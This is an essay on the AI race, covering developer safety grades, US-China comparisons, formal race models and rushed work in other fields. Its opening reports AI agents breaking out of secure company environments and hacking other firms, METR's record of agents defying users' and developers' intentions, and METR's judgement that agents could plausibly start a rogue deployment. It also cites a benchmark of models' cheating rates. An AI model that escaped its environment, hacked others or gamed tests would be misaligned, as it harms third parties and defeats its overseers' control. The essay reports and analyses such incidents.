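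*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Amodei describes Anthropic's cases as similar but less severe. He has an obvious interest in that comparison, though the scale of the OpenAI attack makes it believable. He also warns against treating the attack as one company's failure, and wants every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them.

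METR had already documented dozens of cases across all the major developers, not just these two companies, in which agents clearly went against their users' or developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation.

Unless companies log incidents in the same way, incident counts are weak evidence of which company is more careful. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't look, and one that runs ten times as many agents will have more of it at the same level of care. Serious incidents are also still rare enough for luck to matter. If two equally careful companies each have one serious incident a year on average, at random, there is about a 47% chance that only one of them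 will have any in a given year.

OpenAI's record shows how much a developer's ranking can depend on the measure used. OpenAI came first for risk assessment in the index, whose evidence stopped six weeks before the attack became public. After the attack, it looked like the least careful of the leaders. By December, its newest model had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. Perhaps OpenAI learned a lot in four months, or perhaps the test doesn't recreate the conditions that produced the swarm.

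The graders had pointed out a relevant weakness, that outside testers finished their work on OpenAI's models only after a period of broad use inside the company. They recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins. Anyone judging a developer would have learned more from that criticism than from the C+.

### From practices to probabilities

METR has come closest to assessing something like catastrophic risk from inside the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded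 that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

METR could have been the ideal judge of the safety gap, but it deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It let them withdraw silently before they had approved the release of confidential information, and let them redact such information afterwards. It also says it depends on good working relationships, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These terms seem reasonable for a first attempt, but they mean that the outsiders with the best access to all four companies haven't said publicly which is safest.

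The Future of Life Institute gives grades, Gray Swan reports how often certain behaviours occur, and METR gives a verbal judgement about four companies as a group. None of them attaches a probability of catastrophe to a named developer. The estimates by Greenblatt, Gan and the AI Futures Project are for scenarios, such as a joint slowdown or development at full speed. Anyone who puts a number on the safety gap between, say, Anthropic and OpenAI must therefore add personal judgement to this evidence.

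Even a perfect measure of practices wouldn't be enough to determine the size of the safety gap, because the value of good practices depends on how hard powerful AI is to control, which nobody knows yet. The following figures are invented and hold the two developers' practices fixed.

| How hard control turns out to be | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
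| Moderately hard | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Very hard | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

If the problem is easy, the careless developer probably succeeds too, and if it is very hard, the careful developer probably fails too, so care decides the outcome only when the difficulty is in between. Someone who considers the three cases equally likely should expect a safety gap of about 15 points, while someone who gives the middle case only a 10% chance and splits the rest evenly should expect about 7. If racing shifted the odds of who finishes first by 20 points and reduced both developers' safety by 5 points, it would need a gap of 25 points to break even, so even the 15-point gap would not be enough.

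Anthropic has the best safety grades and some of the most capable models, so its agents may currently be able to do more damage than those of a careless company with weak models. But the safety gap compares what each company would do *if it won*, and in either case the winner would have a decisive system. Today's grades help predict that conduct only if habits persist while the company, its models and the pressure on it all change. They probably persist to some extent, since a company that has never built a serious safety team would find it hard to assemble one in the final months.

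I therefore think the evidence supports a moderate safety gap between the leading group and companies such as xAI or Mistral, with a large margin of error.

 Among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it doesn't reliably show even which company has the lowest risk.

### The United States and China

The argument for the United States to race depends on a Chinese winner being more likely to cause an accident than an American one. In the AI Safety Index, the five American-owned companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. But the American companies' scores are spread over 2 points, and xAI scores lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. On this measure, which American company wins can matter more than whether the winner is American.

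Model test results don't divide neatly by country either. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were among the worst cheaters on Gray Swan's list, and InternetUA names models from the American company Nvidia and from China's Z.ai and Moonshot among them. The two worst models came from xAI and Google. In an earlier comparison, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had steadily low risk scores. Risk scores for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, while xAI's Grok became sharply worse on loss of control.

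None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework. This is weaker evidence of a safety gap than it would be for an American company, because American frameworks partly cover what Chinese regulators address through binding rules. The Future of Life Institute therefore gave its graders a summary of China's national laws, local regulations and technical standards. The graders still objected that deferring entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI.

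China's government has also acknowledged the danger. In November 2023 it joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, treats loss of control as a risk to guard against. Neither document binds any developer, but both suggest that Chinese leaders are aware of the problem.

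China has embraced open-weight models, which add a risk of their own. Once a company such as Moonshot publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or control how others modify it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* covers the risks.

American policy is just as mixed. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. By contrast, they think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

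Yet the US government did restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its launch, because there was a way around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem, and also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks, including loss of control, and began setting up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

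American companies publish more about safety, and the best of them have better grades than any Chinese company, so it is reasonable to expect somewhat lower accident risk from the American leaders. But no source here supports a gap as large as 20 or 30 points. The contest that matters might also be between government-run projects that don't exist yet, and secrecy and haste could make either of them less careful than today's companies.

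### Accidents and the use of power

Many people who want America to win, Aschenbrenner among them, worry less about Chinese accidents than about what the Chinese government would do with a powerful AI that worked as intended. A one-party state could use it to watch everybody and to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it now needs. American voters can remove their government and Chinese citizens can't. That difference is easier to observe than the gap in accident risk, because nobody has seen how either country would handle superintelligence.

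Such enmity can justify racing even when both sides are equally accident-prone. Suppose that each side has a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that racing raises America's chance of winning from 40% to 60% but adds 5 percentage points to both sides' risk. Suppose also that a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, a safe Chinese victory as 40 and a safe American victory as 0. Racing then raises the probability of a catastrophe from 20% to 25% but lowers the expected harm from 39.2 to 37. With these probabilities, racing lowers expected harm if a safe Chinese victory is more than about 28% as bad as a catastrophe.

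One reply is that American power wouldn't be harmless. If a safe American victory counts as 20 units of harm instead of 0, racing raises the expected harm slightly, from 45.6 to 46. The concern is plausible. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic, worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused to allow unrestricted use of its model and then lost a Pentagon contract. Elections and courts restrain a government partly because it needs many people to carry out its orders, and powerful AI could weaken that restraint in America too. Still, only someone very pessimistic about American institutions would think the two victories equally bad.

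Rendall and colleagues reply instead that if superintelligence escapes human control, neither country gets to use it, and the AI itself may end up on top. Political values therefore matter only if humans keep control, which racing makes less likely. They add that at most one side can win a race, and it may not be the United States.

The case for racing on grounds of political power can therefore hold even if the rivals differ little in accident risk. Like the safety case, though, it holds only if racing really shifts the odds of who finishes first and erodes safety only to a limited degree. It also depends on a judgement about how bad a lasting dictatorship would be compared with human extinction, which no index can settle. A government that races for this reason should say that it is accepting a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for a better chance of a free world, rather than present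 the race as a safety measure.

### Judging oneself

The companies at the frontier of AI exist partly because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Amodei and other senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements about how to handle safety and other issues. Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

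The 2026 grades are a crude check on those beliefs. OpenAI scores 0.27 above Google DeepMind, and Anthropic scores 0.38 above OpenAI, so two of the newcomers got better grades than the company they were meant to improve on. But xAI scores 1.63 below OpenAI. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the grades aren't probabilities of catastrophe. Still, the cases show that the belief can be right, and that a founder who has warned about the dangers of AI for years can still build a company with one of the worst safety grades in the industry.

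Research on judgement gives some reason to doubt developers who consider themselves safer than their rivals. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson reported that 88% of a group of American students thought they drove more safely than the group's median driver, though at most half could have been right. But Don Moore and Paul Healy argued in 2008 that people tend to rank themselves above others on easy tasks and below others on hard ones. Controlling powerful AI is hard, so a typical engineer might well be modest about it, but people who start a company to do it better than everyone else aren't typical.

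In a 1995 bargaining experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file from a road-accident lawsuit and asked them to agree on a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When participants knew their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how they read the evidence. Employees of an AI company always know their side before they read a rival's safety report, and many also own shares in their company.

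None of this requires dishonesty. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, and is willing to treat him as the "less-bad-AI-guy" for the sake of argument. But Karpf objects that this concern comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

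Anthropic stands to benefit from the proposal, so its opinion of its own safety shouldn't count for much as evidence, though it may still be correct. Amodei's statement that the company has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit" is also weak evidence, because its rivals could say the same.

Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR continuous access similar to an employee's, and he wants governments to require the same of other companies. Karpf doubts that this would work without government enforcement. He argues that evaluators paid much less than the company's staff would eventually apply for jobs there, and that paying them the same would make them dependent on the industry's money. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. The concessions in METR's own report lend his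 doubts some support, since an evaluator with no legal right to access needs the company's goodwill to get it.

Embedded evaluators would still know much more than the graders of an index, who work mostly from public documents. They would be most useful for comparing developers if they applied the same tests at every company, counted incidents in the same way, and could publish the results without permission. Only a government can force every company to accept those terms. But a government that wants to win a race against China isn't a neutral judge either. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House has kept its framework for evaluating frontier models secret.

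## How much safety does competition cost in formal race models?

In the break-even condition, *a* and *b* are the amounts of safety that each developer loses because of the race. No race for superintelligence has run to its end, so economists and other theorists have tried to derive these losses from the developers' incentives. Their models show which features of a race make the loss large, though their results conflict on several of these features. The models can't predict how much safety a real company would give up.

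### Capability minus safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which several later ones extend, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ. (In the break-even condition, *c* stood for the careful developer's risk.) Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

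A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. µ measures how much talent matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest if it drops all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own.

The teams' choices in equilibrium depend on what they know about each other. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than a rival's victory, because its own victory has an expected value of *s* and the rival's has an expected value of *s* × (1 − *e*). So the team gains ε × *se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made its own system more dangerous for nothing, which costs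 it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With three teams it is 67%.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses

*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. A strong team expects to win and has less reason to gamble, while a weak team has little hope unless it gambles. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.4. The stronger team always wins, and at µ = 1 its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the risk is 67%. In general, the risk is 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) as long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1.

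When every team knows every capability, only the lead matters, measured here in units of capability instead of months. The strongest team wins, with a safety of

*s* = lead/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. The lead between two random teams averages one-third at µ = 1, which again gives a risk of 67% when *e* = 1. Among three teams, the strongest leads the next by only a quarter on average, so the risk is 75%. The general formula is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) for µ up to *e*.

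The table applies the published formulas to these cases and to two milder ones.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger µ, because it leaves teams less to gain by skimping on safety. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Such a team can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway.

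The table is useful for comparisons. In these examples, halving the enmity reduces risk more than removing one of three teams. The percentages are not forecasts for AI, because nobody knows how to measure µ for a real company.

### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, both know this, and each finds the other's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1). If A chooses a safety of 0.5, its score is 0.3, and B can beat it with a safety just below 0.3. B will, because a 30% chance of a safe victory is better than losing. A has to keep cutting its safety until B could win only by giving up all of its own. A reaches that point at a safety of 0.2, which equals its lead in capability. A then wins, with an 80% risk of disaster.

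With *e* = 0.5, A can win with a safety of 0.4. B would have to lower its own safety to 0.2 to win, and it would gain nothing by doing so because it already values A's victory at half of 0.4, which is also 0.2. With *e* = 0.2 or less, A can be completely safe and still win.

The leader's precautions therefore lose it the race only if they slow it by more than its lead. A leader about to be overtaken has almost no safety left, as in Aschenbrenner's tight race.

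Enmity depends partly on how the winner shares the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by all the competitors that whoever wins will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms value those causes as highly as winning, a promise to donate half the prize halves the effective enmity. In the example with *e* = 1, it would raise A's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The promise works only if the firms believe the winner will keep it, and a company with a decisive AI system might be able to obstruct any court that tried to enforce it.

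### Adding a team that really is more dangerous

In the original model, teams that take the same level of precautions have the same probability of disaster. The leader is safer than its closest rival only because its lead lets it take more precautions. So the model shows how competition reduces safety, but it leaves out the inherent difference in safety between teams that the argument for racing depends on.

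The extension that follows is this reference's own derivation, not a published result, and readers should check it before relying on it. It keeps the case in which everyone knows all capabilities, and lets A and B differ in enmity. B decides whether to undercut A by comparing a risky victory of its own with A's victory. Only B's enmity enters that comparison, so A's safety is the lead divided by *B's* enmity. Even if A wouldn't mind a safe victory by B, it can't be any safer while it competes to win. (For enmity below 1 the game also has less safe equilibria, and the published formula describes the safest one. At *e* = 1 there is only one.)

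In the earlier example, A has a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1 for B. If A competes, it wins with a safety of 0.2. If A instead binds itself to complete safety and B knows this, A's score falls to −0.2 and B wins with a safety of just under 0.8. The risk of disaster drops from 80% to about 20% because B no longer needs to take large risks to win.

A smaller sacrifice can increase the risk. If A binds itself to a safety of 0.3 instead of 0.2, B wins with a safety of about 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. A has to commit to more than 0.4 to reduce the risk. If B doesn't believe the commitment, it may keep its safety at zero, where it was when A was competing, and win with a system that is certain to cause a disaster.

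Now suppose that B overestimates its own safety, and its true safety is only *k* times what it believes. If A holds back, B wins with a true safety of about 0.8 × *k*. A does better to race only if this is below 0.2, so *k* must be below one quarter. B would have to believe that its system was about 80% safe when it was really less than 20% safe.

The break-even condition gives the same answer. Racing raises A's chance of winning from 0 to 100% and adds 80 percentage points to A's risk, so it reduces overall risk only if the safety gap exceeds 80 points. This result changes quickly with the size of the lead, as the table shows for a rival with *e* = 1.

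| A's lead | A's safety if it races and wins | Safety B believes it has if A holds back | Racing is safer if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a lead of 0.5, A can win while keeping half of the possible safety, so racing is no worse than holding back even if B judges itself correctly. With a lead of 0.1, almost no error in B's judgment of itself would justify racing. The careful developer's case for racing is therefore strongest when it is far ahead and has the least need to hurry.

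### How far luck decides the winner

In the original model the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Research is less predictable than that, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number *m*, called decisiveness. A state whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)). An advantage of 0.2 gives it a 73% chance at *m* = 5 and an 88% chance at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one by Armstrong and colleagues.

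Races with more luck are generally safer, because cutting corners does less to improve the odds of winning. When two states are level, their payoffs imply a safety of 2/(*me*), again capped at 1. At *e* = 1, safety is 0.2 when *m* is 10 and 1 (complete safety) when *m* is 2. In the original model, two level teams would have a safety of 0.

Luck also weakens the case for racing in the example above. The next table again shows this reference's own calculations, which solve the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues numerically for a lead of 0.2, with *e* = 1 on both sides. The middle columns assume that B judges its own safety correctly.

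| Decisiveness | Risk if both compete | Risk if A binds itself to complete safety | Racing is safer if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 76% | 31% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 58% | 25% | never |

At *m* = 5, A still wins about 31% of the time if it takes every precaution, through skill and some luck. Even if every system B built were certain to fail, competing would leave total safety slightly lower than that. A developer that thinks it must cut corners or lose is assuming a decisive race, and that assumption is usually doubtful early in a technology's development.

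Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is high, it is safer if teams don't know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in decisive races. In their simulation with µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. Rivals who learn that they are almost level both cut corners, while rivals who learn that they are far apart can both be more careful. The laggard then has less reason to take risks, and the leader has no reason to fear that it will. When luck matters more, closely matched rivals gain less by cutting corners, so the reassuring effect of openness outweighs the danger.

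Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, and suppose that democracies would mind it more than autocracies. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. So the states that start out more careful become less careful when their rival is careless, which is the situation in which, according to the racing argument, they should compete.

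The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's work adds to the risk, for example through hazardous tests. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. The original model counts only the winner's safety, so it probably understates the danger of a race in which both sides run risky experiments.

### Whether a close race is worse than a wide gap

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with open information, a wider lead never makes the race less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a reason to doubt this. Its two states make repeated decisions rather than choosing a level of safety once. In every period, each state may learn more about the technology, and each decides whether to use what it has or wait until it understands it better. A state can also use a less powerful version that it already understands well. The technology is completely safe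 once a state reaches the third and highest level of knowledge.

In one example, a developer that uses the most powerful version of the technology available to it runs an 11% risk of disaster, while one that uses the version a step below runs a 1% risk. A laggard at the first level of knowledge has no safer version, so it takes the 11% risk if it acts now. Once it catches up to the second level, it can use the first-level technology at a risk of only 1%. Catching up can therefore make the laggard more careful.

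Whether the laggard gambles depends on its enmity and on how likely its inferior technology is to succeed. If it could live with the leader's victory, or if its technology has almost no chance of succeeding, it waits, and a wide gap is safer. If it dreads defeat and has a fair chance of winning, it gambles, and an even race is safer. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is behind, but not hopelessly so, and can win only by taking a short cut.

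The results differ mainly because the models end the race differently. In the original model, a laggard can win only if its score beats the leader's, so gambling is pointless if the lead is large enough. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that acts has a chance to end the race even when the other side is more advanced. The second model fits a technology that a laggard could deploy in a rough but usable form. It fits less well if the leader's superior system could block the laggard's.

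Stafford and colleagues also describe a case close to the racing argument. A leader facing a reckless laggard sometimes deploys a riskier version itself, in order to win before the laggard causes a disaster. This can be a rational response, but it means that one frustrated competitor makes both sides less safe. The two models have very different practical implications for a careful developer. Extending a narrow lead helps in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but in the model by Stafford and colleagues it may make a patient, capable rival desperate.

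### More competitors

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually add danger because they shorten the leader's average lead or reduce each team's chance of winning without cutting precautions. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and talent matters a lot. Then only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, with µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 4.7% for two teams and 3.1% for three.

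*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also finds that firms favour speed over safety more as their number grows. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only while there are fewer of them than a critical number. Beyond that number, they keep racing although they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

Such a race can continue because, as Dziuda explains in an article from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), firms suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well compete and hope to win. This could explain how a company's leaders can warn sincerely about AI and still spend billions building it.

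Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of disaster once it arrives depends on the critical number of firms. When there are fewer firms than this, each can use some of the extra resources for safety and the risk falls, but when there are more, the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore help in an industry of ten equal competitors and do harm in one with two, although it would slow everyone down in both.

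An earlier model by one of the same economists gives the opposite result on the number of players. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it crosses an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two increases the danger, but adding more players after that makes the group less reckless.

The two models give different results because the danger has a different source in each. In Polborn's earlier model, it comes from how far the players push a shared activity. In the later one, it depends on the precautions the winner could take, and each firm has fewer resources for precautions when more firms compete. The later model seems closer to AI companies that divide staff and computing power between safety and capabilities. The earlier one might suit a danger that depends on how powerful AI systems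 become, regardless of who builds them.

In Polborn's earlier model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. If that is right, a careful new competitor can't make the industry safer by raising the average level of caution. The competitors would have to change the most reckless player's behaviour or remove that player from the race.

### Whether greater danger makes developers careful

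In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find some support for the idea that competition erodes safety only while the stakes are modest. They simulate a population of developers who imitate whichever strategy earns more. Safe developers follow precautions at every step. Unsafe developers move *v* times as fast but have a probability *p* of losing everything they have gained.

When the prize is large and close, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*. Safe development is better for the group if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, because the greater speed of unsafe development then no longer makes up for its losses. But imitation leads developers to choose safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the entire prize.

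If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, everyone skips precautions, and the group gains more from the speed than it loses in setbacks. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that developers choose safety without rules. Between the two, everyone skips precautions, although all would be better off if nobody did. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed only in this middle range and could do harm below it.

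That conclusion shouldn't be applied to catastrophes. In the basic model, a setback harms only the developer that caused it, and the model measures welfare by the developers' average payoff. A 30% chance that a company loses its investment may be acceptable in exchange for faster progress, but a 30% chance of human extinction isn't. Han and colleagues report that the thresholds stay the same if the participants in the race share the damage, but this version still leaves out bystanders' losses.

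When the prize is far away, developers' earnings along the way matter more, and safe strategies do much better. The pattern of competition also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) run the same race on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour is less common on these networks than when everyone competes with everyone, and regulators may be able to influence the whole field through the few best-connected developers. The handful of large AI companies all compete directly, so they look more like the population where everyone competes with everyone.

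An experiment with human players gives less reason to expect danger to restrain anyone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

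Participants often chose the unsafe move even in the 90% group, which did not differ significantly from the 60% group. Han and colleagues' thresholds predict very different behavior in these two groups, although the payoffs in the experiment weren't quite the same as theirs. The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, participants were more likely to play unsafely just after their opponent had done so. This suggests that people in a race respond more to their rival's behavior than to the level of risk, but the analysis was exploratory and the researchers' planned hypotheses about risk had failed, so the finding needs repeating.

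Making the technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both sides always use their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17%. If the risk is somewhat higher, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard does not use its most powerful version. An improvement that brings the risk just below 17% can therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, because the laggard may start using that version. Larger improvements reduce the danger.

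The most pessimistic answer comes from Tan's model of a race that is already under way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, that either developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each developer loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. A developer that deploys first can expect 80 from winning and −200 from the possible catastrophe, or −120 in total. If it waits and the rival deploys, it can expect −200, so deploying first is better by 80.

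If the catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000 instead, the totals are −1,920 and −2,000, and deploying first is still better by 80. The size of the catastrophe cancels out because each developer is exposed to it whoever goes first, so the prospect of shared harm does not stop the race. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which developers deploy despite expecting a loss, and shows that this range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

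The cancellation depends on the risk being the same whichever developer deploys. Suppose the rival would take its time if nobody pressed it, cutting its risk to 15%. If a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, waiting yields −150, still worse than the −120 from going first. If it is a loss of 10,000, waiting yields −1,500, much better than −1,920, so a developer that understood the stakes would wait. If the rival would instead be more dangerous, the saviour premium adds to the motive to go first.

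Whether the rivals can still choose not to start also matters. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. In that model, each side decides beforehand whether to cooperate, so holding back can mean that nobody deploys, whereas Tan's model assumes the rival is already accelerating.

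Even where the cancellation holds, a developer will accept less extra risk to be first when the catastrophe would be worse. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, the developer in the example would let its own risk rise by about 7 points, from 20% to 27%, before it preferred to wait. If the loss would be 10,000, it would accept less than 1 point. So developers may keep racing however bad the catastrophe would be, but give up less safety if they take it seriously.

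That amount also depends on how much the loser loses. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that being first is often no great advantage in ordinary markets, because latecomers can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. They also question whether AI development has a finish line. It may be an endless contest to stay ahead, in which a company that pauses loses some ground but not everything. If a safe second place were worth 60 in the example instead of nothing, and a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the developer would accept only about 3 percentage points of extra risk to come first.

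## Do careful developers stay careful under competition?

In race models, rivals give up some safety to win, but how much they give up depends on quantities that nobody has measured for AI. Researchers have, however, measured how rivalry and hurry affect the quality of work in other fields. AI companies have also published their safety promises, so anyone can compare successive versions and the reasons the companies gave for the changes.

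### Evidence from other fields

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Most of the credit goes to the team that publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to study how this competition affects the work. Every structure in the archive has objective scores for how well it fits the experimental data, regardless of the protein's importance. Hill and Stein also estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts a scientist would have known at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

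They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to roughly the 24th percentile.

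Even if important proteins are harder to work on, difficulty does not seem to explain all of the drop in quality. Controlling for it hardly changed the result. For a better check, Hill and Stein looked at structures from federally funded groups, whose job was to cover many different kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups, but it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty were the only cause. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers also reported that they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be very competitive.

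Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the poor structures, but there might be no second attempt after an AI catastrophe. Hill and Stein estimate that redoing the structures has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure.

Haste affects safety more directly at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though the pressure there comes from deadlines rather than a rival. In 1992 Congress set time limits for the agency's reviews of new drugs. If the agency missed them too often, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. Decisions soon bunched up before the deadlines. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the time limit expired, as in the fourth.

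Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a new "black-box" warning about serious side effects. They also had 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, though that figure is less certain because withdrawals are rare.

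An earlier study by Carpenter shows how much such figures can change. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he first reported severe safety problems in 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, he corrected the figures to 15% and 5%, reducing the difference from more than fourfold to threefold.

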